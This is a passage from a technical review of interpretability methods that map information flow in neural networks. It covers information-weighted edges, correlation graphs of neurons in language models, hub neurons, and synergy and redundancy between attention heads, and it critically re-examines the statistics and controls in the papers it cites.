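In the image version, edges can be negative, which makes the product even harder to interpret. In the first section's example, a correct copy of a bit has a pointwise value of +0.85 bits and an incorrect copy has −2.32. Two correct copies in a row have a product of 0.72, close to the true end-to-end value of 0.71. Two incorrect copies in a row restore the original bit, so the true value is again 0.71, but the product is 5.39.

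A related sum over paths does have a proof. In *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) give each node a contraction coefficient, the largest fraction of information about any earlier variable that can survive the step into that node. For a bit that flips 10% of the time, the coefficient is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so at most 0.64² ≈ 41% of the information survives two such steps. They show that multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the products gives an upper limit on the fraction of information that gets through the whole graph.

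Even this sum is only an upper limit. For two parallel noisy copies of the same bit, it is 1.28, which is more than all the information. Polyanskiy and Wu also give a tighter limit, which is 0.87 in this example. It is the probability that some path survives if each node is deleted at random with a probability of 1 minus its coefficient. Neither limit would help with an ordinary neural network, because without noise every neuron whose output can vary has a coefficient of 1, and both limits allow all the information through.

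### The order of the features

Another problem with the edge formula is that its first term is the same for every feature. This is not a misprint, because *NIF*, a poster about the method by Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, also describes the term as information between a layer and an individual neuron, and their estimator uses the whole layer too. Two features' edges to the same neuron therefore differ only in the small redundancy term, which depends on the order of the dataset's columns.

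Suppose the inputs are three bits, A, B and C. A and B are always equal, C is independent of them, and a hidden neuron copies C. The whole input carries 1 bit about the neuron, so the edges have these weights:

| Feature | Columns in order A, B, C | Columns in order B, A, C | Feature's own information about the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9995 | 0 |
| B | 0.9995 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

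A and B provide no information about the neuron, but whichever has the earlier column scores as high as C. Swapping their columns swaps their scores, even though the data and the network stay the same.

The path rule passes this problem on to the final attributions. Write Rᵢ for the sum in square brackets in the formula, and Wₖ for the total weight of all paths from hidden neuron k to the class. The attribution of feature i is then

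Σ I(X;Qₖ) Wₖ − β Rᵢ Σ Wₖ

with both sums running over the neurons of the first hidden layer. The first part is the same for all features. If the weights Wₖ add up to a positive number, features rank in order of Rᵢ, from lowest to highest. But Rᵢ depends only on the dataset, so the ranking would be the same for every class and for every network, trained or untrained. The first column always comes first or ties for first.

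This holds for exact values of the formula. In practice the estimation errors are probably much larger than the redundancy term, in which case the ranking would mostly reflect those errors. (In a network without noise the exact values are also ill-defined, as with the information plane.) The image version doesn't depend on the order of the features, because it estimates each pair separately and leaves out the redundancy term.

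Using each feature's own information about the neuron as the first term would fix most of this. In the example, C would score 1 and the other two about 0. Two identical useful features would still get slightly different scores, depending on which came first.

### Re-reading the comparison table

The paper's only numerical test of the attributions compares three methods with the raw mutual information between inputs and classes. One of the others is SHAP, which estimates each feature's effect by changing the inputs around an example. The other is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient of the output on the way from a reference input to the actual one. The comparison uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

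| Method | p-value | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.996 | 0.25 |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.75 |
| NIF | 0.011 | 1.0 |

The test results contradict Davis and colleagues' conclusion that NIF does best and that its attributions are likely to come from the same distribution as the raw mutual information. The statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. It reaches its maximum of 1.0 only when every value in one sample is below every value in the other. According to the documentation of SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, two samples may come from the same distribution if the statistic is small or the p-value is high. By this test, integrated gradients is the closest to the raw mutual information and NIF is the furthest from it.

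The paper presents the table as a result for MNIST, but the numbers probably come from Iris or Banknote. For two samples of four values each, the approximation that SciPy used at the time (josef.pktd, 2012, *ks_2samp is not giving the same results as ks.test in R*) gives p-values of 0.0111, 0.1075 and 0.9969, which match the table to within 0.001. Iris and Banknote both have four features, whereas an MNIST image has 784 pixels. The poster has the same numbers as the table and describes experiments only on Iris and Banknote.

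The approximation is rough for such small samples. Eight different values can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and in two of these the groups' ranges don't overlap, so the exact p-value for NIF is 2/70 = 0.029. This is weaker evidence of a difference than 0.011, but it is still evidence against similarity. Integrated gradients got 0.25, the smallest possible statistic without ties.

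The test is a poor choice in any case, because it ignores which score belongs to which feature. If one method gives four features the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the statistic is zero even though the rankings are opposite. If the second method gives 10, 20, 30 and 40 instead, the rankings agree perfectly but the statistic is 1. NIF's result might therefore be due only to the scale of its scores. A rank correlation would have been more informative, but even perfect agreement would only show that NIF recovers a quantity researchers can estimate directly from the inputs and outputs.

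### What later work kept

Later researchers also weighted edges by information, but mostly to decide what to remove from a network. *MINT* (Ganesh, Corso and Sekeh, 2020) weights the edge between two filters in adjacent layers by their mutual information given the other filters in the earlier layer. This accounts for redundancy without depending on the order of the filters.

To estimate it, they split the samples into two halves and rearrange one half so that the two filters become independent given the others. They then mix the halves and connect all the samples with the shortest possible tree. If the filters were already independent given the others, many of the tree's edges would join an original sample to a rearranged one. A small number of such edges indicates strong dependence.

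The method removes the weakest connections and retrains the network once. In a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, it removed 83% of the parameters, and accuracy fell only from 93.98% to 93.43%. In a ResNet50 for ImageNet, it removed about half, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.1%, similar to an earlier pruning method. These results show that the scores are usable for compression, but they don't reliably show which connections mattered, because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the removed ones. Also, if two filters are identical, neither adds information once the other is known, so both score zero and the method could remove both, even if the network needs one of them.

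Venkatesh and colleagues track information about one stated message and score a path by its weakest edge instead of by a product. This would give the correct 2 bits in the chain of copies. Tracking one message also helps in the case where the output uses the wrong bit, because the output then carries no information about the first input. Their edge scores predicted the effect of removing an edge much better in some layers than in others. In the smaller census network, the correlation between an edge's information about the label and the change in accuracy after removing it was −0.77 in the first layer (more information, larger loss) but −0.11 in the second. In the MNIST network it was between −0.19 and +0.03. For groups of neurons or edges in the census network, they did run a random control, and choosing by information reduced bias with a smaller loss of accuracy than choosing at random.

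Adding up the mutual information of single edges can also overstate how much information a whole layer transmits. Mattsson and colleagues, who set a layer's activations at random, call this excess "degeneracy". In networks trained on the Iris dataset, about as small as those of Davis and colleagues, the sum over edges and the degeneracy tended to rise and fall together during training, so the edges could become more informative without the layer transmitting much more.

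Other successors kept the graph of flows and dropped mutual information. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) gives each edge in a transformer a capacity based on attention and computes the maximum flow from the input tokens to the output. Two edges in series, each with a capacity of 2, have a maximum flow of 2, not 4, but ten parallel edges would still count ten times. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) works backwards from one prediction and keeps only the edges that contribute most to each node it reaches.

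*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) weights each edge by the share of a neuron's attribution that comes from an earlier neuron. Unlike amounts of information, these shares, some of which can be negative, can sensibly be multiplied along a path. If half of a neuron's attribution comes from a second neuron, and 40% of the second's comes from a third, then the third contributes 20% of the first's attribution by that route. The researchers also tested their graphs by removing edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for each example, they found that about 100,000 edges were enough for more than 80% faithfulness, a measure of how well the reduced graph reproduces the model's behaviour.

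## Correlation graphs of neurons in language models

Correlations are much easier to estimate than mutual information, so researchers can compute them for every pair of neurons even in large networks. Brain researchers have built graphs this way for decades. In functional MRI, a scanner repeatedly measures the activity of each brain region, producing one signal per region. The researchers correlate every pair of signals, usually discard the weak correlations, and treat the rest as edges between regions. This graph is called a functional connectome. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025) points out that two regions can have a strong edge in this graph without any direct anatomical connection.

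To apply the method to an artificial network, researchers replace the regions with neurons and the moments in time with inputs. Each neuron has one activation per input, where an input is an image for an image classifier or a token of text for a language model.

### What an edge means

If two variables follow a joint bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, their correlation ρ determines their mutual information:

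I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.20 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.83 bits |

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to very little information. The formula can fail completely for other distributions. For example, a correlation graph would have no edge between the first section's variable and its square, although the variable determines its square.

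The opposite error, an edge between neurons that don't affect each other, is more common in neural networks. Suppose neurons A and B each receive the same signal from an earlier layer, plus independent noise with one-ninth of the signal's variance. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, but neither affects the other, so fixing A at zero would leave B unchanged. When a graph covers a single layer, all its edges are of this kind, because neurons in the same layer do not take input from one another.

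Partial correlation corrects for this by measuring how far two variables still vary together once the others are known. In the example, it is zero once the earlier signal is known. It can only correct for sources that the researchers have measured. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) decided against using it in *Functional Network* because it is hard to estimate with so many neurons.

### Choosing a threshold

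Nearly every pair of neurons has some correlation, so researchers usually keep only the strongest. The cut-off can determine the result. Take the first section's six nodes, and suppose that nodes in the same triangle have a correlation of 0.5, C and D have one of 0.35, and all other pairs have 0.2:

| Keep correlations above | Edges | Modularity of the two triangles | Share of shortest paths through C |
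|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | −0.10 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0% |

The activations are the same in all three rows, but C is a central node in only one of them.

In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) used a threshold of 0.3 on three image classifiers and acknowledged that this choice biases their results. Their graphs include the output neurons, so each class has a node. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, the communities separated animals from vehicles. They then removed neurons in order of centrality. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed neurons with high PageRank, which scores a node partly by the scores of its neighbours, than when they removed those with low PageRank. Results for node strength were inconsistent. Strong nodes mattered more on CIFAR-10 and weak ones on pictures of clothing,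 while there was little difference on handwritten digits.

Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the share of edges to keep, between 2.5% and 20%. At the same density, networks trained with dropout had more tightly clustered graphs and longer paths than ordinary networks, while networks with batch normalisation had less clustered graphs and shorter paths. They conclude that dropout makes networks more robust by creating groups of neurons with similar functions, and that batch normalisation makes them more efficient but easier to disrupt. They did not disable any neurons to test this explanation.

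They also found that all their graphs were "small worlds", with short paths and more clustering than a random graph, and took this as a similarity to the brain. But correlation graphs tend to contain many triangles whatever the network has learned. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with neuron B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with neuron C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A random graph has no such constraint, so an untrained network would be a better control.

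Songdechakraiwut and Wu use every threshold instead of choosing one. As the threshold rises, edges disappear, and each disappearance either splits a connected part of the graph in two or breaks a cycle. Their method records the thresholds at which each kind of event happens in a sorted list and compares networks by their two lists. In the six-node example, the list for splits contains 0.35 and four values of 0.5, and the list for broken cycles contains eight values of 0.2 and two of 0.5.

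Researchers trained 80 networks on each of three image datasets: 20 with batch normalisation, 20 with dropout, 20 with an L2 penalty and 20 with none of these. They then sorted the networks into four clusters based on their graphs, without using information about how each had been trained. The purity of the clusters (the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their cluster) was between 0.78 and 0.88. Average test accuracy was the same for all four types, so the graphs contained information about training that accuracy did not.

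Most of this information may be simpler than the word "topology" suggests. The networks for handwritten digits had 192 hidden neurons and therefore 18,336 correlations between pairs of neurons. The first list contains only 191 of these, and the second contains all the others in order of size. The method therefore mostly compares how strong the correlations are overall, regardless of which neurons they connect, and a histogram of the correlations might work just as well. One of the paper's comparison methods matches the graphs entry by entry and does much worse, but it had little chance of succeeding because neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another.

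In a second experiment, each graph came from images of a single class, and the task was to sort 200 graphs into the ten classes. Purity was between 0.46 and 0.57. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compare this with 0.1 for random clusters, but random clusters of 20 would score about 0.2, because purity counts the most common class in each cluster. The result is still well above chance. The two experiments show that training and input affect the graph, but they don't show that the graph's structure affects behaviour, because the researchers did not intervene on the networks.

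### Predicting perplexity from a graph

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, brought correlation graphs to language models and tried to predict how well a model handles a given text. Their measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Lower is better.

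They built a separate graph for each text from one layer of the model. The nodes are the entries of the layer's representation, which they call neurons. GPT-2 has 768 of them per layer, and the largest models they studied have 5,120. Each neuron has one activation per token, and the weight of the edge between two neurons is the correlation between their activations across the text. They collected about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens for most models, trained a probe on 80% of the graphs, and tested it on the rest.

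The probe in the original version is a graph neural network. Each node starts with a list of 32 learned numbers. The probe replaces each node's list with a sum of all nodes' lists, weighted by their correlations with that node, and transforms the result. It then takes the average and the maximum over all nodes, and a small network turns these into a predicted perplexity. Some versions repeat the summing step, so information travels two steps through the graph.

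The predictions were accurate:

| Model | R² with all edges | R² with the strongest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.89 | 0.78 |

(The left column is for one summing step and the right column for two, which worked best in each case.)

With only 1% of the edges, the correlation between predicted and true perplexity was above 0.71. That is high for so sparse a graph, but a correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.5, so the discarded edges did contain useful information. As with other probes, the probe's size also matters. With the strongest 10% of GPT-2's edges and one summing step, R² rose from 0.70 to 0.85 when the number of values per node went from 4 to 256.

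Sparse graphs made it possible to test models with up to 14 billion parameters. The relation holds for all the models but varies in strength, with an R² of 0.92 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Zheng and colleagues did not know which properties of the graphs the probe used. In GPT-2, neither the total strength of the edges nor its distribution over nodes had a clear relation to perplexity. They also had not identified any modules or recurring patterns of connection that could explain the predictions.

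### Graphs against activations

The January 2026 revision of Zheng and colleagues' paper compares how well graphs and activations predict perplexity. R² was about 0.85 to 0.91 with graphs and about 0.4 with activations, which suggests that the connections between neurons contain far more information about performance than the neurons' activity does.

The correlation graph is a function of the activations, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information than they do. The full series of last-layer activations practically determines the perplexity. The model computes its prediction for the next token from each representation, and the token that came next can be inferred from the following representation. An R² of 0.4 must therefore reflect how the researchers summarised the activations and what their probe could extract from the summary.

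The two probes also receive very different amounts of data. For GPT-2, the activation probe receives 768 inputs, one per neuron, while the graph has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 correlations, one per pair of neurons. Testing on new texts guards against simple overfitting but does not remove this imbalance. A fairer test would give the activation probe as many inputs, for example the activations at several hundred positions in the text, or would reduce the graph to 768 numbers.

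A probe may be predicting perplexity partly from text length. Two unrelated series have some correlation by chance, and it is larger when the series are short. If successive activations were independent, the average size of a chance correlation would be about 0.05 for 256 tokens and 0.025 for 1,024. A single correlation is weak evidence of length, but a graph has hundreds of thousands, and most of the edges in GPT-2's graphs are close to zero, so a probe could estimate a text's length quite well. Length helps to predict perplexity because the first tokens of a text have little context before them, which makes them harder to predict, and they make up a larger share of a short text.

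Two results suggest that length is not the whole explanation. The total strength of the edges did not predict perplexity in GPT-2, as it should have if length explained everything. Predictions were also fairly good using only the strongest 1% of edges, which chance correlations should affect much less. How much length contributes is unknown, because the paper reports no probe given only the length. A simple control would shuffle each neuron's activations independently. This would destroy the real correlations but keep the chance ones, so any remaining accuracy would come from length.

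The paper also reports no test on an untrained model, but the original version came close. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to copies of two Pythia models saved during pretraining, and the graphs already had some predictive value after 8 of 143,000 steps. They suggest that models first form a useful structure of connections and then build their language ability on it. But the smaller model could barely predict anything at that point. Its average perplexity was 43,000, and giving all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would result in a perplexity of about 50,000. A more likely explanation is that the graphs reflect properties of the text that make it easier or harder to predict, such as its length, vocabulary or repetition, since even a model with random weights produces repeated activations for repeated words.

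### What the graphs reveal about the text

Other experiments by Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained pairs of probes to recognise when graphs from two models came from the same text. The score is the chance that the probes rank a graph's true partner above another graph chosen at random, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.93 to 0.96 for different generations of Qwen and 0.87 to 0.92 for models from different families. Zheng and colleagues conclude that different models develop similar patterns of connection.

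Length alone could produce scores this high. Suppose text lengths are evenly spread over a range, and the two probes' estimates for the same text typically differ by 5% of that range. About 10% of the other texts would then be a closer match than the true partner, which gives a score of about 0.9. But the graphs must contain more than length. In LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, the researchers matched graphs of pictures with graphs of their captions and got a score of 0.82. Length could not have helped with this matching, because LLaVA divides every picture into the same number of patches.

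The graphs also vary with the subject of a text. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes to sort questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic fields, into ten subjects. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, probes on the graph did 9.4% better on average than probes on the activations. The average graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with the graph for law. Text on some subjects is easier for a model to predict, so a probe could predict perplexity by recognising the subject, without detecting anything about how well the model is working.

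Researchers could check this by comparing copies of one model that differ in their perplexity on the same passage, and testing whether the graph predicts the difference. They could also test whether GPT-2's graphs predict Pythia's perplexity as well as they predict GPT-2's own. If they do, the graphs mainly describe the text.

### Hub neurons

The best evidence that the graph is related to the model's computation comes from removing neurons. Zheng and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons by the sum of the absolute values of their correlations, then set either the highest-ranked neurons (the hubs) or the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Removing the hubs multiplied perplexity by up to 263, much more than removing the lowest-ranked neurons did.

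A few entries of a language model's representations often have far larger activations than the rest, and removing them might do great damage whether or not they are hubs. The revised paper therefore compares removing hubs with removing random neurons and removing the most active neurons. In one experiment, LLaVA had to count the objects in simple artificial scenes with 1% of its neurons set to zero. Accuracy fell far more when the researchers removed hubs or the most active neurons than when they removed random ones, and it fell most with hubs. Correlations therefore helped to locate important neurons, though activity alone was also a good guide.

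Setting the hubs to zero may exaggerate their importance, because transformers rescale each representation to a standard size before most of their computations. Removing a few very large activations therefore makes all the others larger.

Hubs also depend on the coordinates used for the model's representations. Suppose two neurons x and y are uncorrelated, and x has nine times the variance of y. If we replace them with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which is a rotation, the new pair has a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. In transformers such as Qwen2.5, we can rotate all the representations and adjust the weights so that every output stays the same. Correlation graphs change under such a rotation, although, unlike the weight graphs of image classifiers, they don't change when a neuron is rescaled. The original coordinates may still have a special role, because training does not treat all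 directions alike. Repeating the analysis after random rotations would show how much the hubs depend on them.

The removals also don't explain why the graph predicts perplexity. The average graphs for all ten subjects had correlations above 0.9 with one another, so the graph is largely the same whatever the text. A neuron that is a hub for every text can be essential to the model without explaining why perplexity differs between texts. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to change the correlations that vary from text to text and check whether perplexity changes as the probe predicts.

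The intervention on MMLU-Pro questions has a similar limit. Zheng and colleagues fixed individual neurons of Qwen2.5-0.5B at values from −2 to 2 and recorded how often the answers changed. Fixing one neuron in layer 12 changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences, a finding they call preliminary. They picked this neuron after testing many, so some of the difference may be luck, and testing it on new questions would show how much. They also found it by intervening, not from its place in the graph, so the result is not evidence that the graph can identify specialised neurons.

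Some of the same researchers have since studied hubs in more detail. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) found that, in models that process images and text, the correlations between neurons centre more on a small set of recurring hubs in deeper layers. Disturbing these hubs substantially changed the models' output.

### Modules that are active together

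Another way to group neurons is by the inputs that activate them, without computing correlations between pairs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did this for three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran 8,400 prompts through each model, 1,200 from each of seven categories such as coding, mathematics and translation. For each model, they recorded every feed-forward neuron's average activity on each prompt in a table with one row per neuron and one column per prompt.

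The algorithm divides the neurons and the prompts into the same number of groups and pairs each group of neurons with a group of prompts. A grouping scores high if neurons are very active on the prompts paired with their group, with a correction that prevents very small groups. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever group gives the best score, then does the same with the prompts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. It does not use the category labels.

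The groups reflected the content of the prompts. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify each prompt's category from only the average activity of each group of neurons. With 10 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 75.4% of new prompts, compared with 73.4% for the best of five standard clustering methods. With 15 groups, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The advantage over other methods is small but appeared in all three models. The paper does not compare these groups with random groups of neurons, so it does not show how much of the accuracy depends on the grouping.

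Another language model named the groups by summarising the prompts that activated them most. When the researchers divided the neurons into 20 groups instead of 10, a group for algorithmic programming split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. Neurons in the group for finding information were mostly in the first layers, while those for programming were most common around layer 23 of 36. Some groups seem to reflect the form of a prompt more than any skill. With five groups, for example, one was for short, direct questions and another for prompts in languages other than English.

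The claim that these modules are "decoupled" is weaker than it sounds, because the algorithm must assign every neuron to exactly one group. The groups could not overlap even if most neurons served several functions. The paper also shows that each group is much more active on its own prompts than on other prompts, but the algorithm maximises this difference when it forms the groups.

Yu and colleagues did not disable any of the modules, so their results do not show whether the programming module is necessary for writing code. Showing that would require an ablation in which removing the module damages coding more than it damages translation, and more than removing equally active neurons from the same layers damages coding.

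## Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

A correlation graph shows which parts of a model vary together, but not whether two parts provide the same information (redundancy) or are informative only in combination (synergy). *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed a way to measure the two separately, called partial information decomposition. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied an extension of this method to language models and concluded that the models' abilities depend on a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, similar to one in the human brain.

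### Dividing information into four parts

Take two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y. The decomposition divides the information that the sources jointly carry about the target into redundancy (R), information unique to each source (U₁ and U₂) and synergy (S). The four parts must satisfy three equations:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone carries any information about Y, so R + U₁ and R + U₂ are both zero. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero. The two bits together determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of information about it, and all of it is synergy.

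Suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are copies of the same fair bit. Each source carries 1 bit about Y, and the two together also carry 1 bit. Neither source adds anything to the other, so the redundancy is 1 bit and the unique information and synergy are zero.

Most cases are harder, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives

S − R = I(Y; X₁, X₂) − I(Y; X₁) − I(Y; X₂)

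Ordinary mutual information determines the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the amount of either. If one definition gives one more bit of redundancy than another, it must also give one more bit of synergy.

### Competing definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer start from single values of the target. For each value y, they calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of y on average. They take the smaller of the two amounts and average over all values:

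R = Σ p(y) min [ I(Y=y; X₁), I(Y=y; X₂) ]

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that this formula can give the wrong answer when the target is the pair of sources itself. If the sources are independent fair bits, the pair has four equally likely values, and learning either bit leaves two. Each source thus provides 1 bit about every value, and the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though each source reveals a different half of the pair. Harder and colleagues proposed that when the target is a copy of its sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here.

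Research on language models uses two other definitions. Minimum mutual information, or the minimum rule, sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(Y; X₁) and I(Y; X₂). Bertschinger and colleagues consider every joint distribution in which each source keeps its own relation to the target. They define the unique information of X₁ as the least information about Y that X₁ adds to X₂ in any of these distributions.

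Another example from Williams and Beer separates all three. The target is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, X₁ shows whether it is 2, and X₂ shows whether it is 1. In bits, the definitions give:

| Target | Definition | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of independent bits | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair of independent bits | Minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
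| Pair of independent bits | Bertschinger | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three values | Williams and Beer | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three values | Minimum rule | 0.92 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Three values | Bertschinger | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |

S − R is necessarily the same under every definition (0 in the first example and −0.25 in the second), but whether there is any synergy depends on the definition.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Some researchers, for instance, do not accept the objection about the pair of bits. They think the sources do share information, because learning that either X₁ or X₂ is 0 rules out the pair 11. Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no definition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and Harder's condition while keeping every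 part non-negative for every number of sources. The proof uses three sources, so it does not rule out such a definition for two.

### From head outputs to a ranking

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with a key vector for each token so far. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, then outputs the weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. At the word "dog" in "the old dog", for example, a head might give most of the weight to "old" and so bring information about age to that position.

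Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reduced each head's output to a single number, the length of the output vector. (The vector (3, 4) has length 5, the square root of 3² + 4².) They gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting a sentence to writing a dialogue that shows empathy, and recorded this length for every head as the model generated a 100-token answer to each. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they measured experts instead of heads. Experts are small networks within a layer, and the model sends each token to only a few of them.

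For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much information the two lengths at one token provide about the two lengths at the next. They divided this information using integrated information decomposition, which extends the method to two sources and two targets. At each of the two tokens, the information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head, or synergistic, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 parts. They used the part that is redundant at both tokens and the part that is synergistic at both.

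To score each head, they averaged its synergy and redundancy over prompts and over all pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each measure and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th in synergy and 20th in redundancy would score 70.

These scores always add up to zero across the model. Some heads will therefore count as synergistic even if redundancy is much larger than synergy in every pair. The ranking can show where synergy is relatively high, but not that it exceeds redundancy anywhere.

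### The middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the average score was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and late ones, both in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. They relate this pattern to earlier findings that early layers assemble words from tokens, middle layers do more abstract processing, and late layers prepare the next token.

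To find out whether training produces the pattern, they applied the method to copies of Pythia-1B saved during pretraining. The earliest copies had no peak in the middle, and the peak developed gradually during training. This is good evidence that the transformer design alone does not create the pattern, although it comes from a single model. It does not show which of the many things that training changes is responsible.

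They also built two graphs with the heads as nodes, weighting the edges by synergy in one and by redundancy in the other. In every model, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity. They interpret this as a core that integrates information and a periphery of specialised modules.

However, both graphs contain the same heads, so the result compares two kinds of edge, not two regions of the model. Global efficiency also depends on the scale of the weights. If the length of an edge is one divided by its weight, doubling every weight doubles the efficiency but leaves the modularity unchanged. The synergy graph could be more efficient just because its weights are larger, and the paper does not mention putting the graphs on a common scale. High modularity is unsurprising in a redundancy graph, for the same reason that correlation graphs contain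 many triangles.

The comparison with the brain rests on work by Luppi and colleagues, whose procedure Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed closely. In human brain scans, synergy was highest in regions associated with complex thought, and redundancy was highest in sensory and motor regions. The synergy network was more efficient, while the redundancy network was more modular. Humans had more synergy than other primates. Based on these parallels, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence.

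That claim goes well beyond a similarity between two summaries. Both systems have an input end and an output end, and units near either end may vary together because they respond to the same stimulus or prepare the same action. This would make the ends look redundant whether or not the system is intelligent. The hypothesis does make testable predictions about the brain. For example, stimulating high-synergy regions should impair people's ability to transfer a rule to a new context but not their ability to apply it in a familiar one.

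### Disabling, disturbing and training the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the importance of the core in three ways. They first disabled heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with five random orders. For each token, they measured how far the model's predictions had moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log₂ (p/q)

Here p is the probability the intact model gives to a possible next token, q is the probability the damaged model gives to the same token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the intact model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the damaged one gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Both models always received the text the intact model had written, so an early difference could not lead them to different answers. In all four models tested, the predictions changed more when synergistic heads (or experts)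 were disabled first than when the order was random.

A larger change in predictions does not necessarily mean a larger loss of ability, so they also measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. They added random noise to the query and output weights of the 25% most synergistic heads. This lowered accuracy more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to redundant heads lowered it least.

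Lastly, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce written solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. In reinforcement learning, where the model makes several attempts at a problem and is trained towards the successful ones, updating the synergistic half gave the best results.

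The paper reports the synergistic half's advantage as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs. It was about 1.4 over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. These values are large, but they do not measure how many more problems the model solved. If accuracy varied by half a percentage point between runs, a g of 5 would be a gain of 2.5 points. If all three groups varied about equally, the random half scored much closer to the synergistic half than to the redundant half, so most of the gap between the synergistic and redundant halves comes from redundant heads being a poor choice.

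Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training by citing evidence that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. Their experiment does not test this explanation. The two kinds of training used different datasets, and the reinforcement learning used problems from the same collection as the test. With five runs per group, a modest effect of supervised training could also have gone undetected.

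### Heads or layers?

The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so disabling them mainly affects the middle of the model. The random heads came from all layers, and the redundant ones mainly from the two ends. The paper reports no comparison of heads matched by layer, so its results may be due to middle layers mattering more for mathematics, regardless of how synergistic their heads are. Amjad and colleagues found a similar problem with neurons, where combining layers reversed the relation between information and importance.

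The concentration of synergistic heads in particular layers may also matter. If the most synergistic quarter of the heads fills a few neighbouring layers, the noise disrupts nearly all the attention in those layers, whereas noise in a random quarter leaves about three-quarters of the heads in every layer intact.

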